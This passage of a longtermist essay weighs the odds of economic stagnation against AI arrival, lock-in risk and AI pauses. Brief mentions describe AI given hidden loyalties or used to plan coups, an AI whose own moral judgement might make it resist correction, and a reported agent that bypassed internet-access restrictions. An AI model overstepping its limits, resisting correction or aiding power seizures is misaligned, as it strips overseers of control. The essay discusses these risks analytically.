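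Some published estimates of AI's near-term effect meet this modest requirement, and others do not. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. If Acemoglu's figure held for a century, AI would not keep growth above 0.5% once the temporary sources of growth ended. With Aghion and Bunel's figure, growth would stay at about 1%.

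Both estimates cover only the next decade, and those temporary sources won't all disappear in that time. The estimates also predate the models of 2026. So Acemoglu's figure is a reason to doubt that AI has already solved the problem, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could do so by 2070.

Income also leaves out some of the gains from AI. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's effect on health could matter more to people than its effect on output. If AI helped researchers give the average person decades of extra healthy life, most people would call that progress even if the economy grew by 0.4% a year.

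### Fast and slow forecasts

There is still little direct evidence that AI is raising growth across the whole economy. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, and no invention seems to have changed the long-run rate. Castellacci and colleagues reported that the number of research papers has risen without a comparable rise in novelty. The jobs most exposed to AI have not always suffered either. Jones recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

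This record is evidence against a sudden jump, but it is consistent with both a slow technology and one whose effects are about to arrive. If AI's share of research is small and multiplying quickly, the data would look ordinary until just before the change. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they can't include much of what recent models have done.

Forecasts point to an early arrival of the technology, but the expected date has moved later. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the first general AI system at around mid-2030, as MacAskill and Moorhouse noted. By July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed October 2032, more than two years later. The question asks when an AI will pass a set of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the AI from a person. An AI could pass these tests years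 before it did most of the world's research.

The gap between growth forecasts is much wider. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while growth in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation is between 2% and 2.5%. Ten years at 30% would make the economy nearly fourteen times as large, while ten years at 2.2% would make it 24% larger. This difference matters greatly for wages, military power and how quickly people have to make decisions, but very little for stagnation, since even the slow forecast is more than four times the 0.5% threshold.

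AI would probably still arrive before stagnation even if the Metaculus date were thirty years too early. In Jones's model, American growth takes about 70 years to fall below 0.5% after the research share stops rising, and the United Nations doesn't expect world population to peak until the 2080s.

### The limit on AI's share of the economy

Part of AI progress comes from spending a growing share of the world's output, so that part faces a ceiling like the one on researchers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the previous year, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Much of that spending was for AI data centres.

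World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so these four firms already plan to spend about 0.6% of it. If their spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would match today's world output after

ln(120 ÷ 0.725) ÷ ln(1.77) ≈ 9 years

If world output also grew by 5% a year in money terms, the date would be less than a year later. Spending would reach a tenth of world output in about five years, and its growth would probably slow well before then, since people also want houses, food and hospitals. The boom must therefore end soon relative to the centuries this debate covers.

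AI progress would slow but not stop when the spending levelled off. If computation kept getting cheaper at its historical rates, a fixed budget would buy about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much each year as the year before, compared with the recent 4.5-fold annual growth in training computation. If better algorithms and improvements after training continued at their present pace, the combined growth would fall from about 40-fold a year to between 11- and 16-fold. Measured in doublings, progress would run at roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its present speed. It would slow further if finding better algorithms requires ever larger experiments, as it may.

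AI could escape this limit through Davidson's feedback loop, in which it enlarges the economy that pays for it. But it would have to become useful enough, across enough of the economy, before investors lost patience. Otherwise, its fastest progress would be over and forecasts that extend recent trends to 2040 would be too optimistic, though transformative AI could still arrive well before 2100.

### The odds of stagnation, recalculated

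The 2022 estimates can be updated with these results using the same formula, (1 − a) × s + a × r, where *a* is the chance that transformative AI comes first, *s* is the chance of stagnation if it doesn't, and *r* is the chance of stagnation if it does. The table uses Lifland's 25% and MacAskill's 52% for *s*.

| Chance of AI by 2100 | Chance of stagnation without AI | Result if AI always prevents it | Result if AI fails 5% of the time |
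|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 5% | 9% |
| 80% | 52% | 10% | 14% |
| 95% | 25% | 1% | 6% |
| 95% | 52% | 3% | 7% |

The 80% is Lifland's figure from 2022. The 95% is easier to defend now than it was then. If the middle forecast for a general AI system is 2032, almost seventy years remain after that to allow for slower progress and for delays between passing tests and doing most research. Someone who expects the spending boom to collapse and AI progress to collapse with it could reasonably stay at 80%.

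The models give some reason to think that a 5% failure rate is too high for this century. Even with weak links and a shrinking population, growth in the slower simulation should stay above 0.5% past 2100. But the same people built the model and chose its parameters, and Φ could be well below 0.95 if AI proves less useful for research than machines have been for production. With *a* at 95%, *s* at 25% and a failure rate of 2%, the chance of stagnation is about 3%. A range of 1% to 7% seems reasonable for someone nearly sure that AI is coming. MacAskill's estimate in 2022 was 35%.

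With *a* at 95%, *s* at 25% and a failure rate of 5%, nearly four-fifths of the chance of stagnation comes from futures in which transformative AI arrives. In those futures, growth would have stopped because some essential task could not be automated or because a government with access to AI had decided to stop it, so higher birth rates or more funding for human researchers would do little to help.

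## Where long-term effort should go (the debate on priorities to 2026)

Low odds of stagnation aren't enough to decide where effort should go, because even a chance of a few per cent is worth worrying about if the harm would be large enough. However, longtermists have argued for two decades that delay by itself does very little harm.

### Reaching the future sooner or making it better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an argument that seems to make faster technology the best cause for a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible. Our supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

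But galaxies last for billions of years, and people can speed up or delay progress by decades at most. Failing to reach that future would lose all of those years. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the probability of reaching it by one percentage point is worth ten million years. Bostrom therefore concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. On that scale, a 600-year stagnation, the length Lifland expected, would lose only as much expected value as a 0.00006 percentage point increase in risk.

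Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, turned this comparison into a general method. He plots the value of humanity in each year as a curve, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Progress that arrives sooner shifts the curve to the left, while a lasting proportional improvement stretches it upwards:

gain from arriving sooner ≈ (value of the final year − value of this year) × years gained

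gain from a lasting improvement = proportion × value of an average year × length of the future

Suppose this year is worth 1 unit, the average year and the final year are each worth 100, and the future lasts a million years. Reaching every later stage of progress a year sooner gains 99 units, about a millionth of the future's total value. Making every year 1% better gains a million units, about ten thousand times as much. Even the one-year advance would be very hard to achieve. Ord suggests it might take the equivalent of everyone in the world working for a year.

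With the same numbers, a century of stagnation loses about 9,900 units through delay. If it also adds a 0.01% risk of extinction each year, it loses another million units in expectation. Nearly all the harm from a temporary stagnation therefore comes from what might happen during it.

Ord's formula for the value of speeding up progress assumes that humanity ends on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out. If progress itself brings the end closer, perhaps by leading to a weapon that nobody survives, then reaching each stage a year sooner also means ending a year sooner, and the net effect is to lose a year. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. This casts doubt on speeding progress up, but Ord doesn't conclude that progress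 is bad, and he treats the choice between progress and no progress at all as a separate question.

Most lasting improvements would have happened eventually anyway. If someone else would have made the same improvement fifty years later, the gain lasts only fifty years. Ord thinks improvements made before a lock-in may best avoid this problem. If a civilisation's values become permanent on some date, improving them before then could matter for as long as the civilisation exists.

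### A test for both causes

MacAskill's test of significance, persistence and contingency helps to compare the two causes. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give it exact definitions:

significance = extra value ÷ extra time

persistence = total time that a state of affairs lasts

contingency = extra time ÷ total time

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency cancels the durations and leaves the extra value. In their example, a state of affairs is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would exist only in the middle two periods without some event, but exists in all four with it. The event adds 9 units of value over two extra periods, so significance is 4.5. The state lasts four periods, so persistence is 4, and two of those four are due to the event, so contingency is a half. The product is 9, the value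 the event adds.

In applying the test here, the two bad outcomes are a civilisation that dies out during a stagnation and one stuck with bad values. Significance is the share of a good year's value that is lost, and persistence is the share of the future affected. Probability is a separate factor. Tractability is the share of the problem that a programme of a given size, say $1 billion, would remove.

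| | Dying out in a stagnation | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0625% | 5% |
| Significance | 100% | 20% |
| Persistence | 100% | 50% |
| Contingency | 80% | 60% |
| **Expected loss** | **0.05%** | **0.3%** |
| Tractability | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| **Value of the programme, in millionths of the future** | **1** | **3** |

The stagnation probability combines a 5% chance that AI doesn't arrive this century, a 25% chance of stagnation if it doesn't, and a 5% chance that humanity dies out during the stagnation. It leaves out stagnation that happens despite AI, which such a programme would hardly affect. The lock-in probability is based on MacAskill's 10% estimate for this century and the assumption that half of lock-ins are bad.

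The table gives lock-in a contingency of 60% because MacAskill thinks some lock-in is more than 80% likely eventually, so preventing a bad one this century still leaves roughly a 40% chance of a bad one later. The stagnation figure reflects a one in five chance that civilisation would have been lost in some other way. The remaining figures are invented, and readers would do better to use their own.

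Some replacements change the ranking:

| Change to the figures | Value of stagnation work | Value of lock-in work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Extinction risk in a stagnation is 0.1% a year, not 0.01% | 5 | 3 |
| MacAskill's 2022 figures for stagnation | 45 | 3 |
| A bad lock-in costs 2% of each year's value, not 20% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Lock-in work is as likely to do harm as good | 1 | 0 |

On MacAskill's 2022 estimates, stagnation is far ahead. Most of the 45-fold fall since then comes from a drop, from 35% to 1.25%, in the chance of a stagnation that ordinary work could prevent. The likely arrival of AI therefore changes which cause looks better, although a higher yearly risk of extinction is enough to change it back.

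MacAskill and colleagues also show how to account for neglectedness, or how little work others are already doing. If each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount, the value of extra money depends on its size relative to existing spending. If the world spends 2% of its $120 trillion output on research, another billion dollars increases that spending by only 0.04%. To remove 0.2% of the stagnation problem, the programme would have to change policy rather than just pay for more laboratories.

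Governments already have some idea of which policies might work, such as opening research careers to people now kept out of them, admitting more foreign scientists or raising research budgets. Higher birth rates would take decades to help, so fertility policy matters mainly if AI arrives very late.

### MacAskill's change of emphasis

MacAskill's own priorities have moved towards AI. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had once thought it very unlikely that people today lived at an especially important moment in history. He changed his mind partly because people who extrapolated underlying trends, such as the spread of COVID-19 and the growth of AI, kept predicting events better than people who expected the world to carry on as usual. He acknowledged that forecasters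 with excellent records don't share many of his views.

William MacAskill calls his new field "AGI preparedness" and looks for neglected problems that might be about as important as an AI takeover. His essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) sets out the philosophical case. According to a forum post, *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the opening essay argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be worth about as much as ensuring survival.

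This holds only if survival alone isn't enough for a very good future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the claim that, without a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best futures, only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of what is possible. It adds that a narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

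#### Are the outcomes all-or-nothing?

In 2026, effective altruists argued on their forum about Maxipok, a rule of thumb Bostrom drew from his work on existential risk. The rule is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. Critics said this makes sense only if nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. If many fall in between, improving them could matter as much as avoiding catastrophe.

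In one thought experiment, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian rule. Under Maxipok, this government would be worth creating because it removes the extinction risk. But the expected value of the future would be 95% of a good future's value with the government and 99% without it.

There are two reasons to expect the future to be either close to the best possible or close to worthless by comparison. Any civilisation wise enough to survive might eventually discover the right values. The best use of resources might also be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so a civilisation that didn't find it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Critics replied that an immortal dictator might never care what was right, and that different groups might divide the galaxy between them. If the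 groups that used their share well controlled 30% of the galaxy, the future would be about 30% as good as it could be.

One commenter instead concluded that if space is divided up, preventing extinction before the division would matter most. If thousands of independent groups each have an even chance of using their share well, about half of them will, and the total will be hard to change. This argument works only if the groups are independent, and a rule or an AI design adopted before settlement could affect all of them at once.

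Defenders of Maxipok also objected that it was only a rule of thumb. One suggested that most lock-ins with predictable effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, so they would already count as existential catastrophes. Another pointed out that the United States, China and Russia could agree not to destroy the world far more easily than agree on whose values should guide it.

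The critics are more convincing about value, since it would be surprising if no outcomes fell between paradise and ruin. But the point about coordination is also good, and it affects tractability. The two sides disagree less about a permanent global dictatorship, because anyone who thinks it would destroy most of the future's value can oppose it under either rule.

### What work on lock-in involves

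In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists things people could do now, though he warns that many may prove misguided or even harmful. He distinguishes keeping options open from choosing a better path.

Preventing a seizure of power comes early in his list. A leader might build AI that obeyed him instead of his country's institutions. Someone might give an AI hidden loyalties, or a small group might be the only people with AI capable of planning a coup. Developers could make AI follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and limit even senior executives' access to it. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's system controlled the whole army.

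He also wants new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members signed interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

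An expiry date works well against honest mistakes. If a popular law has a 90% chance of renewal every twenty years, it has only a 35% chance of lasting two centuries. But a dictator can renew his own powers as often as he likes, so the safeguard works only if someone prevents the dictatorship first.

Space raises a similar problem on a larger scale. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the earth, so a country or company that collected even a little of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill suggests that new treaties include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources outside the solar system. The clause would meet little opposition today because few people expect it to matter.

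To help people reflect better before they make commitments, he would develop AI for checking facts, forecasting consequences and examining moral arguments. He thinks governments are more likely to use such advice too little than too much. He would also like AI to have some moral character of its own, so that it could question a leader's worst ideas as a good adviser would. That may make it harder to control, since an AI that puts its own moral judgement first may resist correction. Companies also have other reasons to prefer more predictable systems.

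#### Could this work make things worse?

Several of these proposals conflict. If one country led in AI by a wide margin, it could slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken, but it could also use its lead to rule everyone else. A single international project would avoid a race between countries, but whoever ran it might become something like a world government. Forethought acknowledges these dangers and prefers versions that divide power among several companies or countries.

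This makes tractability very uncertain. The table lists a net effect of 0.1% for lock-in work, which could mean a 55% chance of shrinking the problem by 1% and a 45% chance of enlarging it by 1%. If the true odds were slightly worse, the programme would be worthless or harmful. Work on stagnation can also backfire, if faster research produces dangerous technology, but people have much more experience with the effects of research policy.

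Schliesser's complaint that a small movement has appointed itself humanity's legislator also applies to this work, though less to keeping options open than to choosing a moral view for AI systems. Still, forbidding permanent commitments is a political choice, and people who want their constitution or religion to last may reasonably resent it. Work against obvious seizures of power mostly avoids this problem, because people with very different values can agree that nobody should take over the world.

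### The case for people alive now

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases his case on people alive today, billions of whom he expects to gain better medicine and greater wealth from AI. He argues that experts can't agree what a housing policy will do in thirty years, so nobody should accept large losses now because of predictions about the next billion years.

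Barnett thinks Bostrom's argument fits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid might leave a lifeless planet, but Barnett, like MacAskill, thinks AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. Killing eight billion people would be a terrible disaster, but there would still be a civilisation afterwards. However, Bostrom's definition of existential risk, like Ord's, isn't limited to extinction, so an AI civilisation with worthless aims would still qualify. Barnett is right only if an AI civilisation would have considerable value, or if nobody can tell whether it would.

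He doesn't reject every delay. He would accept one year in exchange for a ten-point cut in the risk of extinction, but not ten years for a one-point cut. A rough count shows why. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived:

| Delay | Deaths AI would have prevented | Cut in extinction risk that saves as many people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |
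| 2 years | 120 million | 1.5 points |
| 10 years | 600 million | 7.5 points |

Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would lose nearly a billion lives, which looks too high, since only about 600 million people would die of all causes in that time. The assumption that AI would save everyone immediately is also generous. If it saved a quarter of those 600 million, a ten-year delay would have to reduce extinction risk by about 1.9 percentage points to break even. His judgement that a one-point reduction doesn't justify a ten-year delay would still hold, but by a much smaller margin.

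Bostrom had anticipated much of this reasoning. He noted that someone who cares mainly about existing people should balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age before technology can save them. By his calculation, a two-year delay is worthwhile for a utilitarian if it cuts existential risk by more than one part in 500 million, whereas on the count above it has to cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points.

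Barnett also doubts that delay reduces the risk at all, because cars, aircraft and anaesthetics became safer through widespread use. This is his best argument against a pause in which nobody learns anything. It is weaker when a failure can't be corrected afterwards, because people made aircraft safer by studying crashes, and each crash left others alive to do so. A commenter added that gradual progress gives people more time to adapt to what they learn.

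His demand for evidence of lasting effects is fair. Anyone who wants a delay for the sake of the distant future has to show that the delay would change that future permanently and for the better. The possibility of lock-in addresses the doubt about permanence, but it doesn't show that people who built AI two years later would have better values.

### Pauses, delays and bans

By late 2026 the question had become practical. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. If preventing stagnation depends on AI, slowing AI down might make stagnation a concern again.

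The size of the effect depends on the length of the delay. Suppose AI has a constant chance of about 4% a year of arriving, which gives a 95% chance by 2100, and that stagnation has a 25% chance without AI.

| Delay to AI | Chance of no AI by 2100 | Chance of stagnation because AI is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.3% |
| 2 years | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 years | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| 50 years | 38% | 9% |
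| Until after 2100 | 100% | 25% |

A two-year pause adds about a tenth of a percentage point. That estimate may be too high, because researchers could use the time to prepare and chips might keep improving. A pause at one company adds even less if its rivals continue.

The larger danger is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. If a two-year pause had a 4% chance of turning into a ban that lasted beyond 2100, that risk would add another 0.9 percentage points to the chance of stagnation, about nine times as much as the delay itself. MacAskill's suggestion of expiry dates would therefore suit AI pauses well, because a pause that ends unless governments renew it is less likely to last through habit or neglect.

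MacAskill wants to slow the period of fastest AI progress, but he does not recommend stagnation. He told 80,000 Hours that growth of about 10% a year seemed a good rate. That is twenty times the 0.5% threshold and would double the economy roughly every seven years.

#### Never building AI

A permanent ban would be different, because it could forfeit nearly all of the future's value. In the forum essay that counts indefinite stagnation as an existential catastrophe, people decide AI is too dangerous and live on Earth at roughly today's level of welfare for another 100,000 years, until an asteroid or a volcano kills them. In the units used earlier, their future is worth 100,000, compared with 100 million for the good one, so they lose 99.9% of what was possible without anyone dying early.

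The essay assumes that people can't settle space or protect themselves from such disasters without advanced AI. That is uncertain over so long a period. With a constant population, β = 3 and growth that starts at 1% a year, technology would still become about 14 times better in 100,000 years. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to reach another star, but it might well be enough to deflect an asteroid.

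It also assumes that the ban holds. To have an even chance of lasting 100,000 years, a ban could have no more than a 0.0007% chance of ending in any given year. No government has ever been remotely that stable, and without advanced AI it is hard to see how one could be. The essay is right that *never* building AI could be a catastrophe, but this is only a weak argument against a pause of a few years or even decades.

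### Where the two causes meet

Lock-in and slow growth are connected well before growth falls below 0.5%. If Friedman is right that stalled living standards make people less tolerant, changes in income just before AI arrives could influence the values that AI later makes permanent. A weak decade in the 2030s might therefore do more harm than a much deeper stagnation in the 2130s, when those values might already be fixed.

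The figures from the worked comparison give a rough size for this effect. If weak growth raises the chance that a lock-in is bad from 50% to 55%, and the chance of lock-in this century is 10%, the probability of a bad lock-in rises by half a percentage point. That adds 0.03% to the expected loss, compared with 0.05% from the risk of extinction during stagnation. A mild slowdown at the wrong time could therefore matter nearly as much as the extinction risk people usually fear, though the five-point effect is a guess.

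Catastrophes that leave survivors could have a similar effect. Forethought argues that a nuclear war or a severe pandemic might destroy existing democracies and make people less trusting and less willing to cooperate. Even if the economy recovered within twenty years, the survivors might build advanced AI while they were still afraid of one another.

This changes which efforts against stagnation are most useful. If AI is likely to arrive in the next decade or two, policies that raise ordinary people's incomes within a few years could improve the politics of that period, especially if the gains are widely shared. Higher birth rates wouldn't help in time, because the children would still be at school.
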